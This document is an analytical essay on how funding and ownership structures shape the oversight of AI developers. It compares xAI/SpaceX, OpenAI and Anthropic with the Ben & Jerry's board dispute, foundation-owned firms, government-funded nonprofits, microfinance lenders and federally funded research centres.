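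The listing was meant to bring in about $80 billion, but SpaceX had already promised more than three-quarters of it to creditors and to a seller of radio spectrum. Fortune calculates that this left less than $18 billion for expanding the AI business. xAI no longer has to raise money under its own name, but SpaceX, its parent, does. SpaceX owed $29.1 billion at the end of March, under loan agreements that restrict further fundraising. It also has multi-year compute commitments that it cannot cancel.

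### What SpaceX tells investors about the government

SpaceX reports in *S-1/A#2*, the second amendment to its prospectus, that US federal agencies provided about a fifth of its 2025 revenue, roughly $3.7 billion. It warns that its business could suffer if it fails "to establish and maintain important relationships with U.S. government agencies". Agencies can end contracts when it suits them, and SpaceX expects its standing with them to depend partly on which party holds the presidency and Congress.

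xAI's own Pentagon agreement, the same size as Google's, is tiny by comparison. A refusal like Anthropic's would put at risk not only that agreement but also contracts worth almost 19 times as much each year, in a business that has nothing to do with chatbots. The Pentagon isn't known to have made such a threat to SpaceX, and it may never need to. An xAI manager who wanted to refuse a military use would know what the parent company stood to lose.

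Governments have already used one of Musk's companies to put pressure on another. In August 2024 Brazil's Supreme Court froze Starlink's Brazilian assets over alleged violations by X, which SpaceX did not own at the time. SpaceX warns that this could happen again. Washington Technology's *SpaceX's biggest risk factor might be Elon Musk* (2026) lists the episode and Musk's role in DOGE, the Trump administration's cost-cutting effort, among the outside entanglements that could threaten SpaceX's government business.

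The government needs SpaceX too. The company describes itself as a leader in orbital launches, and by Emerson's rule an agency with few other ways to reach orbit has limited power over it. SpaceX tells investors that it may launch its own payloads ahead of additional government contracts because it wants to build AI data centres in space. Companies rarely announce in advance that they might turn down government work. SpaceX would do so for commercial reasons that favour faster growth in AI.

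SpaceX also warns that AI features such as its "Spicy" image-generation mode and "Unhinged" voice mode raise the risk of explicit, exploitative or nonconsensual content. It discloses investigations into claims that people used its AI to make sexualised images of children. With a mission body, someone could at least be asked to justify continuing to sell these features. SpaceX has none, so the pressure has to come from regulators, courts and the app stores, which can remove its apps.

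### How outside reviewers rated board oversight

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored the safety policies that 12 developers published after a 2024 summit in Seoul. It used 65 weighted criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. One criterion was whether a board committee oversees risk. OpenAI and Naver, a South Korean internet company, scored 90% on it, Anthropic scored 25%, and the other nine, including Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI, scored 10% or less.

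OpenAI earned its score because its policy lets the board see safety processes, demand reports and reverse management's decisions. Naver earned the same score for stating that its board or risk management committee makes the final decision. Google DeepMind refers only to "appropriate corporate governance bodies". Meta scored 75% for its procedure for deciding whether to develop or release a model, but most of the companies did well on that question, and a clear procedure does not provide independent oversight if executives run it.

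The study grades companies' documents rather than their conduct, so a company can score well by publishing a promise it doesn't keep, and a cautious company that publishes little will score badly. Stelling and colleagues acknowledge this. They also assess whether a commitment is present rather than how good it is. The scores on board oversight predate important changes in 2026. For example, Anthropic lost marks for having no dedicated risk committee, but its board now has one.

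The Future of Life Institute's index is newer and uses evidence up to 3 June 2026. Its governance grades cover legal structure and whistleblowing, so they don't directly update the board scores.

| Developer | Board risk committee, 2025 study | All risk governance, 2025 study | Governance grade, July 2026 index |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 90% | 35% | C |
| Anthropic | 25% | 49% | B |
| Google DeepMind | 10% or less | 12% | C− |
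| Meta | 10% or less | 15% | D+ |
| xAI | 10% or less | 16% | F |

xAI scored slightly better than Google DeepMind and Meta on its published commitments, partly because it promised to protect whistleblowers. The index's reviewers, who also looked at legal structure and at how companies had treated staff who spoke up, gave it the lowest grade of the three. For a company with no outside body to enforce its promises, the second approach is probably more informative, though it relies more on the reviewers' judgement.

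Developers can also weaken their published commitments without needing anyone else's agreement. Stelling and colleagues found that in August 2025 xAI replaced a commitment to have outsiders test its safeguards with a statement that it "may" give outsiders unredacted documents. Google DeepMind once wrote that it would update its safety arguments after release, and now says it may do so if necessary. Neither company gave a clear justification. Anthropic also weakened its policy, but it explained why at length. Its trust did not prevent the change, but Anthropic had at least committed to consult a body outside management.

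### What a rich parent changes

Google and Meta can fund frontier AI from advertising, so neither depends on a particular customer to cover next year's computing bill. Outside shareholders also cannot outvote their founders. If Zuckerberg, or Alphabet's founders Larry Page and Sergey Brin, decided a model was too dangerous to release, they could withhold it and absorb a loss that would bankrupt many startups. OpenAI's Foundation has a stronger legal duty to withhold such a model, but much less money to fall back on.

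Google could easily have afforded to keep its 2018 pledge for decades, but its wealth does not require its directors to refuse. The law would let them refuse, as Weiss notes of ordinary companies, but nothing requires them to consider refusal separately from the company's interests, and a founder who disagrees can replace them. SpaceX's board has the same problem, and the company is less financially secure.

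Fan and Nguyen propose that the law should require AI startups to have a safety committee on their boards. Google, Meta and SpaceX are not startups, so the rule would have to be broader to cover them. It would also have to protect committee members from the person who controls the votes. Meta's 2019 privacy settlement offers a model, since it required a committee with independent members who were hard to remove. Zuckerberg controlled most of the votes then too, and the committee exists because a regulator insisted on it.

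## Companies outside AI that are controlled by a mission body

Foundations and trusts controlled large companies long before OpenAI or Anthropic existed. The closest parallel to the AI developers is Ben & Jerry's, an ice cream company whose directors could overrule its owner to protect a social mission. The arrangement held for about twenty years, then broke down in a public dispute that is still in court. Fried and Reiter reconstruct the arrangement's history from the governing documents and court filings, and treat it as a warning to investors in OpenAI or Anthropic.

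### The board Unilever accepted

Ben Cohen and Jerry Greenfield founded Ben & Jerry's in Vermont in 1978 and kept control after selling shares to the public in 1984. By 1999 the share price had fallen to about half its peak, and in 2000 the consumer goods group Unilever bought the whole company. To close the deal, Unilever accepted a board it could not control. Unilever chose two of the 11 directors, including the chief executive. The other nine, called Class I directors, elected their own successors, and Unilever had no right to remove them.

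Unilever kept charge of finance and operations and appointed the chief executive, who managed all the staff. The board was responsible for the social mission, charitable giving and the "essential integrity of the brand". It could block any use of the trademark that most directors reasonably judged inconsistent with that integrity.

The directors could therefore block some actions but had little power to act themselves. They could not direct employees or post a statement on the company's website. They could direct donations to the separate Ben & Jerry's Foundation, which was receiving about $5 million a year by 2025, but Unilever had promised to maintain the company's donations for only ten years. OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee (SSC) has a similar weakness because it can halt a release but relies on the company for staff and information.

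### Twenty years of private disputes

Until 2021 the two sides settled their arguments in private. The directors mostly used their position to campaign, through ice cream flavours that supported Barack Obama's presidency or action on climate change. They also claim one success on a commercial matter. According to a complaint they later filed in court, the chief executive proposed closing a plant in Waterbury, Vermont, in 2008. The directors objected that this would devastate the local economy, and Unilever kept the plant open. If their account is right, a mission body made Unilever drop a business proposal without a public fight. No mission body at an AI developer is known to have done that against management's wishes.

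The peace ended in a dispute over Avi Zinger, whose company had made and sold Ben & Jerry's in Israel under licence since the late 1980s. He also sold it in territory Israel controls beyond its 1967 borders. Around 2014, campaigners began pressing the board to stop those sales. Anuradha Mittal, who became chair in 2018, took up the issue, and in July 2020 the board told management to plan a withdrawal from Israeli settlements. But Israeli law does not let a company sell in one place and refuse to sell in another, so Zinger could not stop selling in the territories unless he also stopped selling in Israel.

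On 19 July 2021 Ben & Jerry's announced that it would not renew Zinger's licence when it expired at the end of 2022. The board had made that decision, but the company's website published Unilever's version of it. The chief executive had staff add a line, which the board had opposed, promising to stay in Israel "through a different arrangement". The board told NBC News that the announcement did not reflect its position.

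Fried and Reiter think the directors went beyond their powers. The mission priorities listed in 2000 included sustainability, philanthropy and opposition to growth hormones in milk, and the company's articles describe the mission as "nonpartisan". But the same passage of the articles commits the company to eliminating "injustices in our local, national and international communities", which a director could easily apply to the West Bank. Unilever had also tolerated years of campaigning on contested subjects. OpenAI's charter leaves "safety and security" undefined, so its directors and investors could have a similar argument.

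### What the decision cost and what it achieved

Unilever's shares fell by as much as 6% in July 2021, a loss of almost $10 billion from a market value of about $150 billion. *Harvard Law* (Gioino, 2026), a Fortune article based partly on an interview with Fried, gives a much larger loss of $20 billion to $26 billion over the following months. Neither figure isolates the effect of the Israel decision. Unilever had also just released disappointing results, and the press report that Fried and Reiter cite for the 6% fall attributed the fall to rising commodity prices. Over the longer period, other events also affected the share price, including Unilever's failed attempt to buy the consumer health business of the drug company GSK.

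Some costs are easier to trace. At least six American states ordered their pension funds to sell Unilever securities under laws against boycotting Israel. Gioino puts the total at almost $1 billion, less than 1% of Unilever's value, so the sales explain little of the fall in its share price. Zinger, consumers in Israel and shareholders in the United States also sued. The activist investor Nelson Peltz had urged Unilever's chief executive, Alan Jope, to end the boycott, and he joined Unilever's board in July 2022. Jope announced his retirement two months later, though Reuters linked that to GSK as well as to Peltz. The boycott clearly harmed Unilever, but Fried and Reiter's claim that Unilever lost far more than Ben & Jerry's was worth depends on how much of the share price fall they can attribute to the boycott.

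In June 2022 Unilever settled with Zinger by giving him the business in Israel and the territories, including the Hebrew trademarks. The directors had set out to end his sales, but the settlement replaced his licence, which could expire, with permanent ownership.

The directors sued Unilever in July 2022, and it agreed to a settlement that December. It would give $5 million over two years to human rights groups that Mittal chose with Unilever's consent. Under a later amendment, it would also spend $2 million a year for at least ten years on Palestinian almonds or the farmers who grow them, bringing the total to at least $25 million. But Unilever refused consent to Mittal's first choices, an arbitrator upheld that refusal in March 2024, and the two sides were back in court by November.

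### Magnum, the courts and the foundation

Unilever announced in March 2024 that it would spin off its ice cream brands, which became independent as The Magnum Ice Cream Company in December 2025. Marrow reports in *Ben & Jerry's Foundation joins lawsuit challenging The Magnum Ice Cream Company* that Unilever kept a 19.9% stake. Fried and Reiter suggest that Unilever may have spun off the brands partly to stop Ben & Jerry's directors from harming it again.

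Magnum then changed the company's bylaws to limit Class I directors to nine years, including time already served, a step Unilever had not taken in 25 years. Mittal and two others had to leave. Magnum also required directors to sign its code of conduct, and the remaining Class I directors resigned rather than sign it. Bloomberg Law's *Ben & Jerry's Independent Directors Edged Out in Magnum Feud* (2026) reported in January that six of the eight directors had gone, leaving only two, who had links to the parent company and Unilever.

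The former directors added the purge to the lawsuit they had begun in November 2024. They had already accused Unilever of blocking statements about Gaza and President Trump and of pushing out a chief executive who supported Ben & Jerry's activism. Unilever denied censorship and said the chief executive had resigned voluntarily. In August 2026 Judge P. Kevin Castel dismissed seven claims and part of an eighth, according to DairyReporter's *Judge dismisses most of Ben & Jerry's claims against Unilever* (2026). He held that the merger agreement did not allow the Class I directors or the foundation to sue on Ben & Jerry's behalf, even over who sat on the board, according to Claims Journal's *Judge Narrows Ben & Jerry's Lawsuit Accusing Unilever of Silencing Social Activism* (2026).

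The agreement entitled Ben & Jerry's itself to a court order against breaches, but once Magnum had emptied the board, the people running Ben & Jerry's had no reason to ask for one.

Days after the ruling, the company named three new independent directors and signalled that it would replace the foundation. *Ben & Jerry's legacy hits bumpy patch with latest turn in corporate saga* (Wells-Spackman, 2026) reports that Cohen considers the appointments improper and that the company says they follow the merger agreement. Some claims about corporate control and unpaid money are still before the court.

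The case has led to other disputes. In September Magnum filed counterclaims alleging that Mittal had fostered a toxic culture and steered about $350,000 from the foundation to a nonprofit she founded. Her lawyer called the counterclaims a pressure tactic (News India Times, *Magnum Says Ben & Jerry's Chair Anuradha Mittal Fostered Toxic Culture*). Mittal is suing Unilever for defamation in California, where a judge said in October that he was unlikely to dismiss her claims but might move them to New York (Eslinger, 2026, *Unilever May Get Suit By Ex-Ben & Jerry's Chair Moved To NY*).

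The Ben & Jerry's Foundation has lost its funding and is challenging the loss in court. Unilever audited it in April 2025, found conflicts of interest and weak financial controls, and cut off funding in June, saying that the trustees had resisted basic oversight. Magnum later told the foundation's three employees to leave their office, as Alfred reports in *Ben & Jerry's Foundation says it will shut down amid legal dispute* (2026). The foundation will suspend its work on 31 December unless it wins in court. Magnum disputes the foundation's account and said in March that it would continue to fund it. Even if the audit was fair, the foundation depended for most of its income on the company it was fighting.

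Ben & Jerry's still campaigns on political issues. Its staff campaigned against "fascism" in Washington in August, and a spokesperson told Food Processing that the mission "will never change" (*While Ben Cohen Continues To Fight*, 2026). *The CEO running Ben & Jerry's while its cofounder campaigns against the owner* (Brady, 2026) puts the brand's growth this year at 9% and its annual revenue at more than $1 billion. Magnum has evidently found that activism can help sell ice cream, but it now decides which causes the brand supports. Cohen and Greenfield are exploring a plan to make the company employee-owned, which would need Magnum's agreement. Magnum replied that the brand is not for sale, according to Mint's *Ben & Jerry's founders explore deal to separate ice cream brand from Magnum*.

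The AI developers' mission bodies have some protections that this board lacked. Unilever bypassed the board by handing over the Israeli business, whereas OpenAI needs the OpenAI Foundation's written approval to sell its main assets. Two attorneys general can also go to court if the Foundation neglects its mission or OpenAI breaks its promises. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust has weaker protection. Under the charter that Fried and Reiter examined, which predates the company's listing, the Trust was entitled only to five days' notice of certain major transactions.

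### Doing too little and doing too much

Critics such as Weiss expect mission bodies to give in to investors, founders and staff. Fried and Reiter accept that this can happen, but they argue that too little attention has gone to the opposite danger, that a mission body may spend investors' money on an eccentric reading of the mission or take a stand that cannot succeed. Its members answer to nobody who will lose money from their decisions, and a company cannot easily reward them for success because nobody can measure progress towards an aim as broad as benefiting humanity.

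Fried and Reiter call an outcome that leaves both investors and the mission worse off "double trouble", and the chance of it "Ben & Jerry's risk". They count OpenAI's 2023 crisis as the second example, because Altman returned, most of the directors who had dismissed him left, and safety-minded researchers later went elsewhere.

Fried and Reiter see an investor override as the best available remedy. If a large majority of shareholders can remove a mission body, its members will hesitate to provoke them. Fried and Reiter doubt that investors would use the override when the public was in real danger, since investors would fear criticism or government action. But they concede that the override also weakens a mission body that is behaving well, and makes it more likely to do too little.

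Fried and Reiter published this in May 2026, when Anthropic's override appeared to belong to its shareholders in general. Since the listing, the founders and staff together have held that power, and outside investors cannot use it alone. This change, which is not the remedy Fried and Reiter had in mind, gives the trustees less reason to worry about investors who want higher profits and more reason to worry about the executives whose company they oversee.

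They also predict that few companies will deliberately adopt a mission body that investors cannot remove. Gioino points out that Ilya Sutskever and Mira Murati, who both founded AI companies after leaving OpenAI, gave neither company a mission body. That fits the prediction, though a new company short of money may avoid such arrangements simply because investors dislike them. Fried and Reiter draw a lesson for governments from the prediction: if only one or two developers have mission bodies, the others will take up whatever profitable projects those developers abandon.

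They do not expect another crisis at OpenAI soon, because its current directors were presumably chosen to behave differently, competitors have caught up, and engineers could take an abandoned project elsewhere. They worry more about the directors' successors, whom nobody can predict. Fried told Gioino that if OpenAI's structure lowered its share price in a listing, he would not be surprised to see the company ask the attorneys general to change the 2025 agreement.

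### Three kinds of mission control

Foundations and trusts have long controlled successful companies. Fried and Reiter address this as an objection by sorting these companies into groups, and they think only the last group in this table has a severe conflict built in.

| Group | Company | Who controls it | What the controlling body is for |
|---|---|---|---|
| No outside investors | Bosch | A trust with 93% of the votes, while a charitable foundation owns about 94% of the shares | Carrying on the founder's company, whose profits support his charitable aims |
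| | Patagonia | A trust with all the voting shares, while a nonprofit owns the rest | The purpose set by the founding family |
| | Mozilla | A nonprofit foundation that owns the whole company | The foundation's public mission |
| Mission suits investors | Hershey | A trust with about 80% of the votes | Paying for a school |
| | Novo Nordisk | A foundation that appoints most directors | Stable ownership, and money for research and charity |
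| Built-in conflict | Ben & Jerry's, until 2025 | Self-electing directors, on mission and brand only | The social mission |
| | OpenAI | The OpenAI Foundation | AGI that benefits all of humanity |
| | Anthropic | The Trust, which elects most directors | The long-term benefit of humanity, balanced with other interests |

The Hershey Trust owns shares in the American chocolate company to support a school and its pupils. Its trustees would break their legal duty if they chose directors who gave up profits for some other cause, and Hershey's directors must put shareholders first in any case. The trust needs dividends, so it has little conflict with investors who want them too.

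A foundation controls Novo Nordisk, the Danish maker of diabetes medicines. The foundation must provide a stable basis for the company's business and research, and must also support medical research, diabetes care in hospitals, and scientific and humanitarian causes. Fried and Reiter argue that it meets the first aim simply by keeping control, but can meet the others only if the company keeps paying it.

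Even in this group, investors and a foundation can want different things. A foundation that will never sell denies other shareholders the premium a bidder might pay, and makes it almost impossible for an activist fund to force changes. This may help a company with social commitments, because a controlling foundation can turn away the kind of bidder that worried Hart and Zingales.

Control by a trust also has costs for the other shareholders. In a 2008 article on Hershey, the legal scholars Jonathan Klick and Robert Sitkoff found evidence of agency costs, which are losses that arise because the people in charge do not bear the full consequences of their choices. Company directors may follow the trustees' preferences even when the trustees' legal duty is financial, though a shared interest in profit reduces this problem.

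Hershey and Novo Nordisk are two of many companies controlled by foundations. Such companies are particularly common in Denmark, where Carlsberg is another example. *The Governance of Foundation-Owned Firms* (2021), by Henry Hansmann and Steen Thomsen, is a study of this kind of ownership that Fried and Reiter cite. Fried and Reiter think their account of Novo Nordisk could apply to most or all of the Danish companies that foundations control.

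These companies are good evidence that a body with no private owners can run a business competently, but much weaker evidence that it will give up money for a mission, because their foundations seldom need to. Directors' duties also differ, since Danish law can hold directors liable for losses they cause the company deliberately or through negligence, while OpenAI's directors must ignore shareholders' interests on safety. A list of thriving companies also leaves out any that failed under the same kind of owner.

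OpenAI may be moving unintentionally towards the Hershey model, in which a nonprofit controls a company to earn income. The legal scholars Ofer Eldar and Mark Ørberg distinguish control for income from control meant to make the business itself serve a social purpose. OpenAI formally has the second kind. But the Foundation's grants depend on the value of its stake, and Fried and Reiter expect directors who enjoy giving this money away to become less willing to sacrifice profit. Investors would welcome that, but the attorneys general who kept the Foundation in control wanted it to restrain the business, which it has much less reason to do if its main role is funding good causes.

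### Companies without outside investors

At Bosch, the German engineering group, the trust holds nearly all the votes and the founder's descendants hold the rest. Patagonia, the outdoor clothing company, has had a similar structure since 2022, when the Chouinard family gave all the voting shares to a trust and the other shares to a nonprofit. The family still helps guide the trust, the nonprofit and the company.

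These arrangements remove the conflict that Fried and Reiter describe by removing one side of it. A frontier AI developer could hardly copy them. Patagonia's founders gave away a business that could cover its costs, whereas OpenAI spends far more than it earns and needs others to fund the difference. People who do so in exchange for shares want a return.

Mozilla shows that a company without outside investors can still depend on a funder. The Mozilla Foundation owns all of Mozilla Corporation, which makes the Firefox web browser, so no outside shareholder can press for higher profits. But Mozilla has long earned most of its income from Google, which pays to be Firefox's default search engine and also makes Chrome, the dominant browser.

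By Emerson's rule, Google's power over Mozilla depends on what another search company would pay for the same position. If the best alternative offer were far lower, Mozilla's directors would have to weigh a large budget cut before doing anything that put the contract at risk, even though they have complete legal control. Control rights protect a mission from shareholders but do little to protect it from a customer or supplier that the organisation cannot replace, such as an AI developer's cloud company.

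### How much three cases can show

Fried and Reiter know of only three companies in their last group, and two of them have had a crisis. By the end of 2026 the three had run such arrangements for a combined 31 years or so, counting Ben & Jerry's only up to 2021. If crises occurred at random and at a steady rate, two in 31 years would be statistically compatible with a rate anywhere from one every four years to one every 130 years. The three companies also differ so much in size, industry and legal form that an average would mean little.

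The two crises may not have had the same cause. In their account of double trouble at OpenAI, Fried and Reiter assume that the directors were trying to make the company safer. WilmerHale instead attributed Altman's dismissal to a loss of trust, though some of the directors' testimony linked trust to safety. Fried and Reiter acknowledge that the directors may simply have disliked Altman, but argue that the damage was the same whatever the motive.

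That reply works better for investors than for the mission. If the directors mainly wanted to remove a chief executive they could not believe, they failed, but they did not cause the opposite of what they wanted. The harm to investors was also brief, since the staff's share sale went ahead three months later. Fried and Reiter doubt that directors chosen by investors would have caused either crisis. They may be right, but ordinary boards also dismiss founders and later regret it.

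Ben & Jerry's fits the theory better, although events since May have weakened one part of it. Fried and Reiter describe its directors as fully insulated, meaning that the owner had no way to remove them. Magnum removed them within weeks of the spin-off by rewriting the bylaws. Fried and Reiter reply in a footnote that the legality of this was in dispute and that for more than four years everyone had behaved as if the directors could not be removed. Castel has since dismissed most of the challenge. If the rest fails too, Unilever may have had an override and either not known it or not dared to use it. The case would then be less an example of directors whom nobody can remove than of a contract so unclear that neither side knew how much power it had.

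Fried discloses that he served as an expert witness in a confidential arbitration connected to one of the disputes in the paper, but he does not identify the dispute or the side that hired him. Much of the paper's detail on the Israel decision comes from Unilever's court briefs, though it also cites the directors' complaints. These are reasons for care with the paper's judgements, such as the claim that the directors had no business taking a position on the West Bank. The main facts are not in doubt, since both sides agree on the announcement, the transfer to Zinger and the lawsuits.

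Anthropic, the third case, has not yet had a conflict that outsiders could study. At the end of November 2026, Dario Amodei said that the company was delaying training of its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and safeguards. A mission body exists to demand sacrifices like this, but it is unclear from Brady's report who made the decision or whether the trustees were involved. Fried told Gioino that somebody might copy Anthropic's structure if it worked for 10 or 15 years, but Ben & Jerry's arrangement had worked for that long by 2015 and still failed six years later.

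## Nonprofits and research centres that depend on outside funding

Three companies are too few to measure how often money overrides an organisation's purpose. There is far more evidence on nonprofits and small lenders that came to rely on one kind of funder. None closely resembles an AI developer, but researchers have studied hundreds at a time and can compare those that took more of a funder's money with those that took less.

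### Government money and nonprofit boards

New York City provides many of its services through contracts with nonprofits. *Does Government Funding Alter Nonprofit Governance?* (O'Regan and Oster, 2002) examines whether these nonprofits' boards behaved differently when more of their money came from government. *Governance Practices Among Nonprofit Organizations Contracting with New York City* (Oster, Millstein and O'Regan) describes a survey that reached the executive directors of over 400 of the contractors and more than 4,000 board members. Every organisation had city contracts, so the study compares those that got a larger share of their money from government with those that got a smaller share.

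Trustees of the heavily funded nonprofits were significantly less likely to do traditional board work such as fund-raising, and more likely to monitor the finances and engage in advocacy. Some of this is harmless, since trustees have less reason to seek donors when the city provides the money, and a government customer wants accurate accounts. But a board that has stopped raising money has fewer alternatives if the city changes its terms, which by Emerson's rule gives the city more power.

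In *When government becomes the principal philanthropist*, Guo (2007) surveyed urban charities and classified their boards by their strength relative to the chief executive and by how well they represented the community. Guo then used a multinomial logit model to estimate how likely a charity was to have each type of board, controlling for other features of its surroundings. The more a charity relied on government funding, the less likely it was to have a strong, representative board.

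The two findings are compatible. Trustees can check the accounts more carefully and still lose influence to a chief executive who writes the funding applications and knows the officials, as resource dependence theory predicts.

Closer monitoring can also be good for a charity. In a 2011 dissertation, *The Effects of Funding Sources on Agency Costs in Not-for-Profit Organizations*, Im predicts lower agency costs at nonprofits that get more of their revenue from government grants, because funders who restrict their money also watch it more closely. Even if correct, this prediction would not contradict Guo, because a government agency could make a charity thriftier and its board weaker at the same time.

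Government money may not have changed these boards at all. Suppose a city has 100 charities, and half have boards that watch the accounts carefully. The city gives contracts to 40 of the careful charities and 10 of the others. Now 80% of the contractors and 20% of the rest have careful boards, although no board has changed its behaviour. O'Regan and Oster note that agencies could influence boards by selecting certain contractors or by using their power over them afterwards. A charity with a weak board and few local donors might also turn to government because nobody else will fund it.

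Following the same organisations over time is better. *Business Executives on Nonprofit Boards* (Wang and Elfenbein, 2026) does this for a related question, using tax filings from 2010 to 2021 to compare American nonprofits that newly appointed business executives to their boards with similar ones that did not. This design still has a weakness, because a nonprofit may appoint an executive when it already plans to change.

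The order of events is clearer at OpenAI. Its investors asked it to end its profit caps before it published its restructuring plan, though its managers may also have wanted the change.

### Microfinance and the measurement of mission drift

Microfinance lenders make very small loans to poor people, often without collateral. They historically relied on grants, subsidies and members' savings, and many later adopted a commercial approach. Supporters of the commercial approach argued that donations could never fund loans for enough borrowers, much as OpenAI argued that donations could not pay for AGI. *Microfinance mission drift?* (Mersland and Strøm, 2010) cites a 2007 survey in which 41% of 704 lenders could not support themselves without donors. Critics feared that profit-seeking lenders would abandon the poorest customers.

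Researchers cannot observe a lender's priorities directly, so they look for signs of drift in its loans. The usual sign is average loan size, because poorer people tend to borrow less. Mersland and Strøm also checked whether lenders favoured women, worked in rural areas, and lent to groups whose members vouch for one another. These measures are imperfect. The average loan, for example, grows both when a lender drops its poorest customers and when those customers prosper and borrow more.

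Mersland and Strøm studied 379 lenders in 74 countries between 1998 and 2008. Rating agencies had collected the data, which makes it more reliable than lenders' own reports. But lenders mainly sought ratings to attract outside money, so the sample probably leans towards commercially minded lenders. The average loan was under $750 after adjustment for local prices, and it did not grow over the period, even though income per person in developing countries nearly doubled. Group and rural lending increased, and only the preference for lending to women weakened.

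Their model shows how a search for profit could still cause drift. Leaving out deposits and risk, it comes down to

average loan = (profit per borrower + cost per borrower) / interest margin,

where the margin is the gap between the interest rate the lender charges and the rate it pays for its own money. Suppose the margin is 20%, each borrower costs $60 a year to serve, and the lender wants $20 profit from each. The average loan must then be $400. If investors want $40 of profit, it must rise to $500, which excludes people who need less. If the lender instead cuts its costs to $40 per borrower, it can earn the higher profit on $400 loans.

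The data fitted this account. Lenders with higher profits per borrower made larger loans, as did those with higher costs, and costs mattered more. Mersland and Strøm conclude that efficiency can offset the tendency of profit-seeking to increase loan size. They also cite a 2007 study of 124 lenders in 49 countries, in which Cull and colleagues found that lenders could pursue financial goals aggressively and stay true to their mission.

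*Impact of the Increasing Adoption of a Commercial Approach on Microfinance Institutions*, a larger and more recent study covering 2,102 lenders in 114 countries from 2002 to 2016, is less reassuring. Commercial lenders had more borrowers but also made larger loans relative to national income per person, which the study interprets as mission drift. They were not significantly more profitable or better able to cover their costs. The study's statistical method is meant to account for the possibility that successful lenders are more likely to go commercial. The lenders reported their own data, though the study excluded those with the poorest records.

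The two studies can both be right, because the average loan size across an industry can stay flat while commercial lenders move upmarket, if other lenders make more small loans. Having more borrowers is not always a benefit. In the Indian state of Andhra Pradesh, aggressive expansion by commercially minded lenders led to a crisis in 2010, after many clients had taken on more debt than they could manage.

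Loan size also doesn't show when a lender increases profit by raising its margin. In the example above, the lender could keep its loans at $400 and raise its margin from 20% to 25%. It would still serve the same poor people, but they would pay more.

### The Compartamos listing

Compartamos, a Mexican lender, charged very high interest. It began in 1990 with grant funding, became a full bank in 2006 and had 616,000 borrowers by the end of that year, according to *What Would Leland Stanford Do* (2007). Its shares began trading in April 2007. CGAP, a development group that had given Compartamos some of its early grants, reports that investors applied for 13 times as many shares as were on sale and that the price rose 22% on the first day.

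Salmon (2007), in *Outsize Returns From Investing in Microfinance*, reports from CGAP's review of the sale that Compartamos charged more than 100% interest a year and earned a return on equity above 50%. The share price was 27 times annual earnings, so any manager who later cut interest rates would disappoint investors who had paid for continued high profits. Salmon reads the review as showing that the owners gained at the expense of poor borrowers.

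Existing owners of Banco Compartamos sold 29.9% of its shares in its initial public offering, according to *Oferta Pública Inicial de Banco Compartamos* (2007), so the proceeds went to them and not to the bank. Commercial investors usually defend their profits by saying that their money pays for growth, but that defence does not apply to this sale. Anthropic's listing, by contrast, added tens of billions of dollars to the company's own reserves.

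CGAP (2007) lists the owners at the time:

| Owner | Share |
|---|---|
| Compartamos AC, the founding nonprofit | 39.2% |
| A fund run by ACCION, a microfinance nonprofit | 18.1% |
| International Finance Corporation, part of the World Bank Group | 10.6% |
| Directors and managers | 23.7% |
| Other private Mexican investors | 8.5% |

They had paid about $6 million for their shares between 1998 and 2000. Mersland and Strøm write that the listing earned a handful of people $450 million, which is probably too high. If that figure covers the whole sale and every owner sold in proportion to their holdings, private owners received about $145 million.

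Organisations with a public purpose therefore owned 68% of the bank, enough to outvote the managers on ordinary matters, but borrowers still paid more than 100% interest. These owners may have thought that high profits helped the bank reach more people. They also gained from the profits, as the OpenAI Foundation gains from OpenAI's, so it is hard to tell which reason persuaded them. CGAP had given grants and owned no shares, so it made nothing from the sale.

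### Research centres with written limits

US government rules limit which contracts its federally funded research and development centres can accept. Outside organisations run these centres on behalf of government agencies. The earliest date from the Second World War, when the government needed scientists for projects such as the atomic bomb. Gallo (2026), in *Federally Funded Research and Development Centers (FFRDCs)*, counts 41 centres sponsored by 12 agencies. They spent more than $31 billion of federal research money in the 2024 financial year. Universities run some of them, and the nonprofit research institute RAND says it runs four, three for the Pentagon and one for the Department of Homeland Security.

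Section 35.017 of the Federal Acquisition Regulation, the government's purchasing rules, sets the terms for federally funded research and development centres. A centre must meet a special long-term need that neither government staff nor ordinary contractors can meet as well. It gets unusual access to government staff and equipment, and to confidential data from the government and its suppliers. In return, it must act in the public interest with objectivity and independence, avoid conflicts of interest and disclose its affairs fully to its sponsor. It is not supposed to use its access to compete with private companies, and can work for others only when the private sector does not offer the same work.

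The Federal Acquisition Regulation's *Sponsoring agreements* requires the centre and its sponsoring agency to state in writing the centre's purpose, whether it may accept outside work, and from whom. The centre may not compete with other organisations for federal contracts, except contracts to run such a centre. An agreement lasts up to five years, and the agency can renew it after a review.

The Federal Acquisition Regulation's *Research and Development Contracting* (2025) also requires all work to fit the centre's purpose, mission or special competence, and bars the centre from manufacturing in quantity unless a law allows it. Before renewing, the agency must ask whether it still needs the centre, whether anyone else could do the work, and whether the centre has stayed objective and independent. If the agency no longer needs the centre and no other agency takes it over, the centre must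 close. A 2025 rewrite simplified the wording and kept these limits. Nearly all agencies have adopted the interim version, and formal rulemaking has begun, according to *FAR Council Begins Rulemaking to Implement FAR Overhaul*.

Congress and the agencies have added limits of their own, partly because they worried about "mission creep", the expansion of a centre's work beyond its original purpose. Gallo reports that some Department of Energy laboratories need an in-depth review before taking on outside work that exceeds 20% of their operating budget. Congress also caps the staff time that the Pentagon can buy from its centres each year. Pentagon officials told government auditors in 2018 that demand was well above the cap, so some work had to wait for later years. The cap thus delays paid work without any director having to turn down a customer.

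The limits have gaps. The cap does not cover work for other agencies, and the ban on competing does not apply to the rest of the organisation that runs the centre. An operator can also grow by running more centres. MITRE, another nonprofit, runs six centres for different sponsors. Together, the centres spent about $2.4 billion of federal research money in 2024.

Industry groups complain that private companies could now do much of this work, and that centres protected from competition have little reason to keep costs down. But the Department of Energy estimated in 2009 that bidding to run a centre cost a contractor $3 million to $5 million. It also found that new operators had mostly performed no better than the old ones.

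### The price of a single sponsor

Federal agencies supplied 92% of RAND's American contract and grant revenue in the year to September 2025, up from 89% the year before, according to its *Consolidated Financial Statements*. Legis1, a website that tracks lobbying and legislation, reports that this reliance exposed RAND to the Trump administration's widespread contract cancellations in 2025.

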